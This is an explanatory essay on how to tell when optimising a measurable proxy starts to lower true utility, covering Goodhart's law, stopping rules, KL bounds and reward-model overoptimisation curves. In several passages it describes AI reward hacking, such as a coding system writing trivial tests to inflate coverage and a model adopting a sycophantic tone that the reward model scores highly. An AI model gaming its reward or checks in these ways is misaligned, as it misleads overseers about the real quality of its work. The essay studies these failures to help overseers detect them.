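# How to tell when true utility is falling if it cannot be measured directly

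## The problem: stopping when things get worse requires knowing that they are

People and institutions often pursue a goal they cannot measure by raising a number they can. Schools raise test scores to improve education, governments raise GDP to improve welfare, and AI developers train systems to give answers that score well in order to get good answers. This often works for a while and then starts to do harm. Stopping when things get worse would limit the harm, but it requires someone to recognise that they are getting worse without measuring the goal directly. Economics, the evaluation of public programmes and AI safety all face this problem.

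In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth describes a university department that wants to do good research and sets out to maximise its publication count. At first the research improves as the count rises. But time is limited, so the staff start to worry less about whether a paper is original or significant, and eventually they flood the journals with variations on one paper. The research gets worse even though the count keeps rising.

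*True utility* is how good a state of affairs is by everything that matters to the person or group concerned, whether or not anyone can measure it. For the department, it is research success in the full sense. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that people optimise in its place, here the publication count. *Unmentioned features* are those that true utility depends on but the proxy leaves out, such as originality and significance. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard people or machines push the proxy. A department applies far more of it by tying every promotion to the publication count than by glancing at the count once a year. *Proxy failure* occurs when optimising the proxy makes true utility fall. The term comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), which uses it more broadly, for the tendency of any rewarded proxy to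 become a worse approximation of its goal. The paper notes that the divergence is often only partial.

Two older statements describe the same problem. Under Goodhart's law, which grew out of British monetary policy in the 1970s, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control (Goodhart, 2006). *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, by the social psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), argues that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more the indicator will distort the processes it should monitor. One of Campbell's examples is the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes a police department solves. Under pressure to raise it, police gave lighter sentences to burglars who confessed to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist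 whose fieldwork Campbell cites believed many of those confessions were false.

In AI, the proxy is often a *reward model*, which developers train on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. They then train the system on those scores, because people could not judge every output themselves. *Reward hacking* occurs when an AI system scores well on its proxy in ways that do not serve the intended goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a coding system that has to maximise test coverage and may write trivial tests that run every line without testing the logic.

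Reward hacking can occur without proxy failure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the AI judge favored, but the system identified defects as precisely as before, so by that measure the work had neither improved nor deteriorated. A stopping rule has to catch the worse case, in which the score rises while the work deteriorates.

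### Two features, one of them unmeasured

Neth's analysis builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe a state of the world as a list of features, each of which is good to have more of, and they assume limited resources, so that past some point more of one feature means less of another. Neth shrinks the list to two. Let x be happiness and y beauty, and let true utility be x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimiser raises happiness alone and the proxy is x. The feasible states are those with

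2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

Each further unit of either feature therefore uses twice as many resources as the one before. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32, which gives a true utility of about 6.64.

Suppose things start at (3, 3). Neth makes no assumption about the route that the optimiser takes, only about where it ends. Here is one possible route:

| State (x, y) | Resources used (of 20) | Proxy: x | True utility: x + y |
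|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

(The figures are rounded.) The first step uses spare resources, so happiness rises without any loss of beauty. The spare resources run out at (3.58, 3), and after that happiness can rise only if beauty falls, at a worsening rate. The next step gives up one unit of beauty for 0.42 of happiness, and the last gives up two units for only 0.25. The proxy rises at every step, so its four readings don't show where true utility began to fall. The route ends with no beauty because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, an optimiser that settles on the best state for its proxy drives every feature the proxy omits to its minimum.

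If the optimiser instead starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, it still ends at (4.25, 0), but true utility rises to 4.25. Whether proxy optimisation does harm overall therefore depends on where it starts. Even here, if the route passes through (4, 2), true utility reaches 6 and then loses most of that gain. A group can be better off than when it started even though its true utility has been falling for some time.

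The same pattern appears with more features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content-recommendation system with four: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the designers optimise the first two, overall utility rises, flattens and then drops. Optimising any other pair also ends in a loss of utility.

### The stopping rule

Neth proposes a remedy called "chill optimization". You build the best proxy you can and optimise it. If true utility starts to fall, you stop, look for a better proxy, and repeat. On the route from (3, 3), this would mean stopping at about (3.58, 3), where true utility is 6.58 out of a possible 6.64.

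The rule is appealing because it requires so little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose a more ambitious remedy, in which the proxy keeps changing so that it always covers the features to which true utility is currently most and least sensitive. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best feasible state. But it requires measuring every feature and how strongly true utility responds to each one, and Neth objects that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

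The stopping rule requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. For example, suppose we replace x + y with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which maps every value to a number between 0 and 1. The four states on the route now score 0.9975, 0.9986, 0.9975 and 0.9859, but the turning point is unchanged. Two people who disagree about how much better one state is than another would still stop at the same moment if they rank the states the same way.

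The drawback of this rule is that it may never reach the best state, and it may bring no gain at all, since true utility can fall from the first step. It does limit the loss, but how well depends on the *overseer*, the person, institution or AI system that judges whether things are getting better or worse. If the overseer spots the fall at (4, 2), true utility is back at its starting value of 6, but if they spot it only at (4.25, 0), it is 1.75 below that.

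### Why even the direction is hard to know

Statisticians have good methods for monitoring a number continuously and ending an experiment early. These methods do not solve this problem because they assume that the number is the true outcome, as *PROXIMA* (2026) points out in a discussion of online experiments. Some tools for catching over-optimisation in AI also require knowing the true outcome. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on AI systems for legal reasoning, defines a warning signal as the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. The correlation stays near 1 while the proxy is reliable and drifts towards 0 or below as it becomes unreliable, but nobody can compute it without a record of the true reward.

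The rule therefore falls back on what Neth calls "an overall sense of things getting better or worse". He doubts that this sense is reliable in general, in humans any more than in AI systems, for three reasons:

1. True utility may depend on features that nobody can measure. The head of the department sees the publication count and does not see the originality that went missing.
2. The effects of optimisation may arrive late, so that things look fine when the damage is already on its way.
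3. Other causes may be at work. True utility can fall because of a hostile actor or a natural disaster while the optimisation itself is helping, and good luck can equally hide a proxy that is failing.

The two-feature example shows roughly how much the first of these matters. An overseer who reads x = 3.58 knows that beauty is between 0 and 3, so true utility is between 3.58 and 6.58. At x = 4, beauty is between 0 and 2, so true utility is between 4 and 6. Between the two readings, true utility may have risen by as much as 2.42 or fallen by as much as 2.58. The overseer can calculate these bounds only by knowing the resource limit exactly, so the uncertainty is worse in any real case.

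Even measuring the missing feature would not always show whether true utility is falling. Between (3.58, 3) and (4, 2), happiness goes up by 0.42 and beauty goes down by 1. That is a loss if the two count equally, as they do in Neth's example, but a gain if happiness counts more than about 2.4 times as much as beauty. When some features rise and others fall, the direction of true utility depends on their relative weights, which people may not know or may not agree on. The more features there are, the more weights the overseer has to get roughly right. A proxy can fail because of its weights alone. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes conditions under which even a proxy that covers every attribute humans care about can be catastrophic.

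Campbell opened his paper by admitting that "often we cannot tell whether the project had any impact at all", because too much else is changing at the same time and too many other projects affect the same indicators.

Australian science policy is a real counterpart to Neth's department. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler reported that the country's share of publications in the Science Citation Index had grown by 25% in a decade. Over part of the same period, its citation impact had fallen from sixth among 11 OECD countries (1988) to tenth (1993). Universities were receiving significant funding based on their publication counts, with little attention to quality, and Butler concluded that this had produced more papers of less impact. In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (2017), van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom repeated the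 analysis with longer time series and rejected her main conclusions. Even with national publication records and more than a decade of hindsight, researchers could not agree on whether the policy had made Australian research worse, and the citations they were arguing about are only a proxy for good research.

An AI overseer with the same records faces the same missing features, the same delays and the same difficulty in separating causes.

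### What "measured directly" excludes

To measure true utility directly, an overseer would need a reading that covered everything that matters, weighted it correctly, and was available when the decision had to be made. No overseer has such a reading, and neither do researchers who plot "true reward" against a proxy. Wahi calls true reward an idealisation that studies approximate with imperfect instruments, such as independently written tests or expert review, and asks researchers to state what their instrument actually measures.

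Even without a direct measurement of true utility, a good deal of evidence remains. Some of it is partial. In the recommendation example, advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money, and community well-being is extremely hard, so a designer willing to spend both can track three of the four features. Some evidence is expensive, as when a department pays outside scholars to read twenty of its papers closely. Some comes late, since it takes ten years to learn whether anyone still builds on those papers ten years on. And some is indirect, such as a journal editor's complaint that the last three submissions were essentially the same paper.

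The informal part of this is useful evidence. Campbell observes that meters in physics laboratories often malfunction, and that people usually discover the fault through qualitative knowledge and some expectation of what the meter should show. He wanted evaluators to collect the judgements of staff, clients and outside observers systematically. Where those judgements contradict the numbers, evaluators should doubt the numbers until they understand why, though he thought neither source infallible.

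Every later step in detecting a fall relies on these kinds of evidence. The easiest evidence to gather comes before the optimisation begins, when the department can still ask what its publication count leaves out.

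## Before optimising: find what the proxy leaves out

Before anyone optimises a proxy, an overseer can often work out which features are at risk and whether losing them could outweigh the gains. Predicting when true utility will start to fall is much harder. The general model behind the two-feature example helps with the first task and shows why the second is difficult.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general model, true utility depends on L features and the proxy on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Every feature uses up limited resources and has a minimum value. The optimiser may take any route through the feasible states, as long as the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value.

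### Why unmentioned features fall to their floors

To prove that unmentioned features end up at their floors, suppose the optimiser has settled on a state where one of them, say community well-being, is still above its floor. Lowering well-being slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, which does not depend on well-being. Using those resources on a feature that the proxy includes would then raise the proxy, so the optimiser would not have settled on the original state.

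This proof does not use true utility, so, as Neth points out, the result also covers a proxy that people adopt only because it usually rises and falls with what they care about. If they care only about x but maximise y, x still ends at its minimum, however closely the two moved together before.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that every feature always uses up some resources. Features sometimes support each other. A recommendation system that makes its users miserable may drive them away and lose their advertising revenue, so optimising for revenue would protect well-being to some extent. For each feature the proxy leaves out, the overseer should ask whether cutting it frees anything that could raise the proxy. If not, the feature is in less danger, at least from this mechanism.

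### The recommendation system in numbers

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, true utility is the sum of advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model expresses as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, so let it be A + B. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. Suppose this means (2, 2, 6, 6), and that no feature can fall below 0. Here is what happens if the optimiser always raises the two measured features together and cuts the other two together:

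| State (A, B, C, D) | Resources used (of 100) | Proxy: A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 100 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 100 | 12 | 19.48 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 100 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and costs 1.86 of true utility.

True utility starts to fall after (5, 5, 5, 5) because of what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much true utility a feature adds per unit of resources spent on it. In this example, a feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, a unit of resources adds three times as much true utility when spent on revenue as when spent on diversity. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the two add the same amount, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) revenue adds only a seventh as much as diversity.

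The overseer can use sensitivity to judge the first steps in advance. Suppose the proxy covers the J features with the highest sensitivity in the current state, and weights them correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small increases in the proxy will then increase true utility, provided the optimiser doesn't waste resources. Without that condition there is no guarantee even for the first step, because a wasteful optimiser could wreck diversity for a negligible gain in revenue.

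The example also shows how much each extra feature in the proxy adds to true utility. If the optimiser runs to the end, true utility finishes at 10 when the proxy covers one feature, 14.14 when it covers two, 17.32 when it covers three and 20 when it covers all four. The system started at 16, so true utility falls overall unless the proxy covers at least three features.

Another option is to hold the features the proxy omits at their current levels. If the designers could keep diversity and well-being at 6, the optimiser would have to stop at the second row of the table, with a true utility of 19.48. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under such a restriction, every gain in a suitably built proxy is a gain in true utility. But the restriction is hard to enforce for features that nobody can measure or that nobody has thought of.

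### When the losses outweigh the gains

Pushing a feature to its minimum is not always harmful. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y and resources require x + y ≤ 5. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so true utility and the proxy are both highest when x is at its minimum. Predicting harm therefore requires a further condition.

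Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is *compactness*. It requires that, for every level of true utility, the states that reach that level with the available resources form a closed and bounded set when the floors are ignored. Loosely, going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or takes true utility below the chosen level. Diminishing returns and rising resource requirements tend to produce this. Under compactness, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any given level, provided that some feature the proxy omits has a low enough floor.

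Neth has two objections. One is that the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the proviso about floors. The theorem shows that optimisation would be terrible if some feature could fall far enough, but perhaps none can. In the two-feature example, optimising from (2, 2) left things better overall because there was a floor under beauty.

His other objection is that compactness rules out any true utility with a lower limit. Suppose utility can never fall below −100. Then every feasible state has a utility of at least −100, and if features have no lower limits, the set of those states is unbounded, since one can always lower a feature further. Compactness therefore fails, but proxy failure is still possible. People who think there is a limit to how bad things can get should not have to conclude that their proxies are safe.

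He proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state where true utility is at its highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state where that feature is at its floor is worse than the present.

Minimal Balance implies that the best state for the proxy is not the best state overall, though the group may still end up better off than it began. Actual Balance implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves the group worse off than it began.

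People can often judge Actual Balance without putting numbers on anything, because they only have to compare extreme states with the present. For example, Neth suggests that the university department that maximises its publication count might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but that no number of papers would make up for losing significance altogether. The condition is less plausible where the present is already bad, as in a department that publishes almost nothing and so has little to lose.

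Failing the test does not prove safety, though. In the recommendation system, even with well-being at 0, the other three features could bring true utility to 17.32, above the starting value of 16. The same is true if only diversity is lost, so Actual Balance fails. But optimising revenue and engagement quality still ends with true utility at 14.14, because well-being and diversity, the two unmentioned features, are lost together. An overseer should therefore also ask whether losing *all* the unmentioned features would leave true utility lower than it is now.

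### How much is at stake, and why there is no date

Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true utility of the best feasible state minus the true utility of the state where the proxy is highest. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility of that same proxy-maximising state. For the recommendation system, the ideal loss is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86 and the actual loss is 16 − 14.14 = 1.86.

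Ideal proxy loss is the most utility worth giving up to do without the proxy. Here it is 5.86, so the designers should find and maximise true utility instead if doing so would use up less than that. The same reasoning applies to partial improvements. Adding diversity to the proxy cuts the ideal loss to 2.68, so it would be worth giving up to 3.18 of utility to measure diversity if the optimiser runs to the end. The actual loss becomes −1.32, which is a gain. These calculations require true utility to have a meaningful scale, so in practice most groups could only make rough estimates.

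All of these results describe where optimisation ends, but Neth stresses that they don't describe how quickly it gets there, which depends on the route. Suppose the recommendation system raises revenue alone, first with spare resources and then at the expense of well-being. True utility peaks at about 18.95, when the proxy is 7.48. By the time well-being reaches 0, the proxy is 9.75 and true utility is 15.75, already below where it started. On the route in the table, true utility is almost 20 when the proxy is 9.75. So even a designer who knew the resource limit and every weight exactly would need to know the route to choose a proxy value at which to stop.

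### When the proxy is true utility plus error

So far the proxy has measured some features perfectly and ignored the rest. A proxy can also be wrong case by case, as when a reward model overrates one answer and underrates the next. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies such proxies, modelling the score as true utility plus an error. In one version of the model, the optimiser keeps only candidates that score above a threshold, and more optimisation pressure means a higher threshold.

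The result depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose true utility follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compare two proxies. One has errors that follow the same bell curve. The other is exactly right in 999 cases out of 1,000 and overrates the remaining case by 10 points. In both, the error is independent of true utility. The average true utility of the candidates that pass is then:

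| Minimum score | Bell-curve error | Rare error of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.00 |

With bell-curve errors, very large errors are so unlikely that a high score usually comes from a good candidate with a moderate error in its favour. Selecting harder therefore keeps raising true utility, though by less than it raises the score. If errors are instead rare but large, a score of 5 almost always comes from an ordinary candidate that the proxy has badly overrated, and the whole gain in true utility disappears.

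The second proxy looks better at first. Its correlation with true utility is about 0.95, against 0.71 for the other, and it does much better at low thresholds. Someone who tested both under light optimisation pressure would therefore choose the wrong one.

A rare error of exactly 10 points lowers true utility only over a limited range of thresholds, because thresholds well above 10 would start to select good candidates again. This recovery does not happen with a *heavy-tailed* error, where the probability of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size grows, so even larger errors are never rare enough to ignore. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, extreme selection brings true utility back to the average of unselected candidates. If the errors have a light enough tail and true utility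 has no upper limit, stronger selection raises true utility without limit.

Unlike the resource model, this one never predicts an outcome worse than no selection, as long as the errors are independent. True utility can still fall far below its peak, and a stopping rule should detect that fall.

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The language model can give a tiny probability to outputs that the reward model vastly overrates, and so reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost identical to the original and being no more useful.

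Independence is the weak point of the reassuring half of the theory. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility follows the same bell curve and the proxy is exactly right for every case more than one standard deviation from the mean. Only the middling cases have errors, which follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. This sounds like an improvement on having such errors everywhere. But a score of 10 is now far more likely to come from a middling case with a big error than from a truly exceptional one. However high the threshold, the average true utility of the candidates that pass never rises above 1, whereas with such errors everywhere it would grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but under extreme selection the middling cases that pass are mostly those close to 1.)

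Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, by examining how scores were distributed and, for the larger one, searching for text with extreme scores. The results were consistent with light tails, which is somewhat reassuring, but they provide very little evidence that errors are independent of utility. Earlier experiments with small reward models had found that true performance falls under strong optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because errors and utility were not independent.

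Designers can check part of this in advance by scoring a large, varied sample and reading the highest-scoring cases closely. They can also cap the score, since a bounded proxy can't have unlimited errors. But capped rewards would penalise a trading system no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Harm needs a reason

Not every imperfect proxy eventually turns harmful. Stuart Armstrong's *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often confuse. It is trivially true that maximising a proxy raises true utility less than maximising true utility itself would, but it is not trivially true that true utility eventually falls.

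He starts with a proxy and a true utility that follow each other at first and then diverge in the familiar way. He then defines a new true utility as twice the proxy minus the old one. For example, if the proxy goes from 10 to 20 to 30 while the old true utility goes from 10 to 15 to 12, the new one goes from 10 to 25 to 48. The new utility follows the proxy at first as closely as the old one did, then rises further and further above it. So incompleteness alone cannot explain why we expect proxies to fail.

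Critics replied that this is cheating, because the new goal has the proxy built into it. People normally choose a proxy because it has tracked their goal under ordinary conditions. Strong optimisation leaves those conditions, and past correlation is no reason to expect the proxy to keep tracking the goal. Armstrong also gives a more natural example, in which someone who cares about average welfare maximises the welfare of the worst-off person. These two quantities are partly linked by logic, since the average can't be below the minimum. Even so, average welfare can fall if helping the worst-off person takes a great deal from everyone else.

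On both views, the overseer has to ask why the proxy would keep tracking the goal in conditions far from today's. If the two compete for the same resources, that is a reason to expect them to diverge, while a definition or law of nature that links them may be a reason to expect the relationship to hold. Past correlation alone should not reassure anyone who plans to optimise the proxy hard.

### Four ways for the link to break

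Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. They make a good checklist, because each suggests a different question about the department's publication count:

| Variant | What happens | What the department should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for error | How much of a very high count is luck, or a field where papers are short? |
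| Extremal | The proxy reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds | Has anyone seen good research at twice our current count? |
| Causal | Intervening changes the relationship between proxy and goal | Did good research produce the papers, and will producing papers another way bring it back? |
| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the proxy | Who gains from a higher count, and what is their cheapest way to raise it? |

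The regressional variant of Goodhart's law affects every inexact measure. It includes the model in which the proxy equals true utility plus independent error, so it may be harmless or may wipe out the gain.

Extremal failure has two possible causes. The relationship between the proxy and true utility may always have been more complicated than it looked over the observed range. Or the relationship may change at some point, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure and the readings become too low. The loss of features that the proxy leaves out fits best under extremal failure. In the recommendation system, for example, trading diversity for revenue is worthwhile up to a point and harmful beyond it.

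A causal failure can occur even when the regulator understood the original relationship perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a plan to build windmills where the wind is strong. Enough windmills will slow the wind and make the original measurements useless.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Even if the department's staff are less cynical than the breeders, a promotion rule that rewards the number of papers gives them a reason to split a long paper into three. Someone who would benefit from the rule can probably describe this tactic before the rule takes effect.

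### Writing the list

The practical result of all this is a document, which the department should write before the publication count affects anyone's pay or promotion. It might begin like this:

| What the count leaves out | Can the department trade it for papers? | How low could it go? | What would show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | Yes, by turning one result into several papers | Close to nothing, if journals keep accepting the variations | Overlap between an author's recent papers; complaints from editors |
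| Significance | Yes, since small, safe questions take less time | Close to nothing | Outside scholars' judgements of a sample; much later, whether anyone builds on the work |
| Correctness | Partly, by skipping checks | Referees catch some errors, but many get through | Corrections, retractions and failed attempts to repeat results |
| Supervision of doctoral students | Yes, hour for hour | The minimum number of meetings in the rules | Students' accounts; how many leave or finish late |
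| Teaching | Partly: the timetable fixes the hours but not the preparation | Full hours, badly taught | Visits to lectures; later lecturers' views of what students know |
| Willingness of staff to stay | For a while, by overworking them | Limited, because people who leave stop adding to the count | Sick leave, resignations and exit interviews |

The second and third columns show where to look first. Originality and significance deserve most of the effort because they are easy to trade away, can fall almost to nothing and matter a great deal. Staff retention is less at risk, because losing people eventually lowers the count as well. Setting a minimum for supervision would limit how far it can fall, but only if someone checks that the meetings are real.

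The department should then apply the two tests of balance to the list. For each feature, would any number of papers make up for losing it completely? Would losing all six at once be worse than the present? If the answers are "no" and "yes", the department has strong reason to expect harm if it pushes the count far enough, though the tests don't show how far that is.

The list will be incomplete, because its writers can include only what occurs to them. Doctoral students and junior staff would bear much of the loss, so they may notice omissions that the head of the department would miss. The department should also record the state of each feature before optimising begins. If outside scholars first read its papers two years later, they may be able to tell that the work is unoriginal, but not whether it used to be better.

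## Watch the proxy and the path of optimisation

Once optimisation is under way, the easiest evidence to collect is the proxy's score over time. The department gets its publication count every year whether or not anyone assesses originality, and an AI developer gets a reward score at every training step. These scores alone can't show whether true utility is rising or falling, but an overseer can infer more if they also know how much the system's behaviour has changed and how wrong the proxy can be.

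### One record, two worlds

Wahi gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A language model gives five kinds of answer, and a reward model's scores are the proxy. The developers use *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A larger n means more optimisation pressure. The shares, scores and first world's true utilities below are Wahi's. In the second world, the two rarest kinds of answer are about as good as their scores.

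| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Proxy score | True utility, first world | True utility, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

In the first world, d and e might be long, confident answers with little content, while in the second they are the best answers.

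To find how often the system returns a c, note that a single answer is an a, b or c with probability 0.96, and an a or b with probability 0.80. With eight answers, the best is a c if all eight are at most a c and at least one is a c. The probability of this is 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or about 0.55. Repeating this for each kind of answer gives the averages:

| n | Proxy score | True utility, first world | True utility, second world |
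|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

In the first world, true utility peaks at n = 8, then falls as d and e crowd out c. In the second, it rises throughout. The proxy record is the same in both because the system chooses answers by their scores alone. More frequent readings or better statistics would therefore not show which world we are in.

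The proxy column shows no sign of the turn in true utility at n = 8. The proxy's gains shrink with each doubling after n = 4, but they shrink by exactly the same amounts in the second world. Waiting for the proxy to level off doesn't work either because, as Wahi points out, true performance may start to decline while the proxy is still improving.

Any inference from the record therefore needs an assumption that links the proxy to true utility. Sometimes the assumption can rest on a causal link, as when overworked staff leave the department and the publication count eventually drops. Otherwise the overseer has to get the assumption from somewhere else, and the value of the inference depends on how well they can check that assumption.

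### How far the behaviour has moved

Developers can often measure how far a system has moved from its starting behaviour, even when they can't tell whether it has improved. The usual measure is *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each answer the new system gives, developers take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer is now than at the start, then average these logarithms. The result is 0 if nothing has changed.

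For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. This bound is 1.20 at n = 8 and 4.55 at n = 256. The exact values in the five-answer example are lower, at 1.11 and 4.17, because answers of the same kind tie.

KL divergence can limit how much harm the proxy's errors have done. Suppose the error on any single answer, meaning its score minus its true utility, always lies within a range of width M. Then the average error can have grown since the start by at most

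M × √(KL/2).

This holds because the average can change by at most M times the share of probability that has moved between answers, and Pinsker's inequality limits that share to √(KL/2).

In the first world, the errors run from −0.10 for c to +0.90 for e, so M is 1. At n = 8 the average error may have grown by up to 0.75, but the proxy has risen by only 0.48, so true utility could have risen or fallen. In the second world, M is 0.10. The average error can have grown by at most 0.07, so true utility must have risen by at least 0.40. The proxy record and the KL divergence are identical in the two worlds, so the conclusions differ only because M does. Knowing M requires knowing how badly the reward model can misjudge an answer that appears once in 200 tries. If the errors are heavy-tailed, no finite M exists.

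Even with the right M, the bound doesn't guarantee that true utility has improved. It also compares the system only with its starting point, so a system could be well past its peak and still pass. Once the KL divergence reaches 2, the bound is no longer informative, because it is at least M and the average error can't grow by more than M anyway. In the example, this happens before n = 32.

A longer distance doesn't always mean more danger, either. Wahi imagines three equally likely answers, all worthless, of which the proxy overrates the second by one point. One system moves a long way towards the first answer (a KL divergence of 0.28), and the proxy's average overrating of its answers falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another moves only slightly (0.013) towards the second answer, and the average overrating rises to 0.40. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the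 same problem in real systems, where a model can adopt a sycophantic tone that the reward model scores highly while its overall KL divergence barely changes.

### Curves from a stand-in for the truth

One way to learn when true utility usually starts to fall is to build a test case where it is known. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as true utility. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model.

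The gold score rose, flattened and fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the early gains come and β reflects how quickly they fade. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples.

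If the formula holds, two early gold readings are enough to predict the peak, in this example 0.8 at d = 1 and 1.2 at d = 2. But if the second reading were 1.25, the predicted peak would move to about 6,400 samples. The error would do little harm, because the curve is so flat near the top that the true score would still be 1.23. Still, early readings are a poor guide to when the true score will start to fall, even when the shape of the curve is known.

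Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict gold scores well up to n = 60,000. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so a KL limit that suits one method may be badly wrong for the other. A gold reward model also does not capture the difference between what human judges prefer and what people really want. Gao and colleagues advised caution about extrapolating their curves because they thought more capable systems might one day manipulate the proxy deliberately.

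*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the curve depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, which earlier work could not describe cleanly. It uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would raise the peak gain by only about 40%.

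Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that the KL limit should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Past that limit, further optimisation cannot increase the best guaranteed gain and may do harm. The theory gives an upper bound on the gain but does not predict when true utility will fall. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

The rise and fall is also only one of several possible shapes. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four for methods such as best-of-n:

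| Shape | What happens to true utility as pressure increases |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | It keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | It rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | It falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | It falls from the first step |

The two worlds above are examples of the first two shapes. Wahi also describes a proxy that overrates the most common answer, a. Using this proxy to pick the better of just two answers lowers true utility from 0.31 to 0.18, so there is no early period of improvement to learn from. In the third shape, an overseer who follows the stopping rule and stops at the first fall would miss the later gains.

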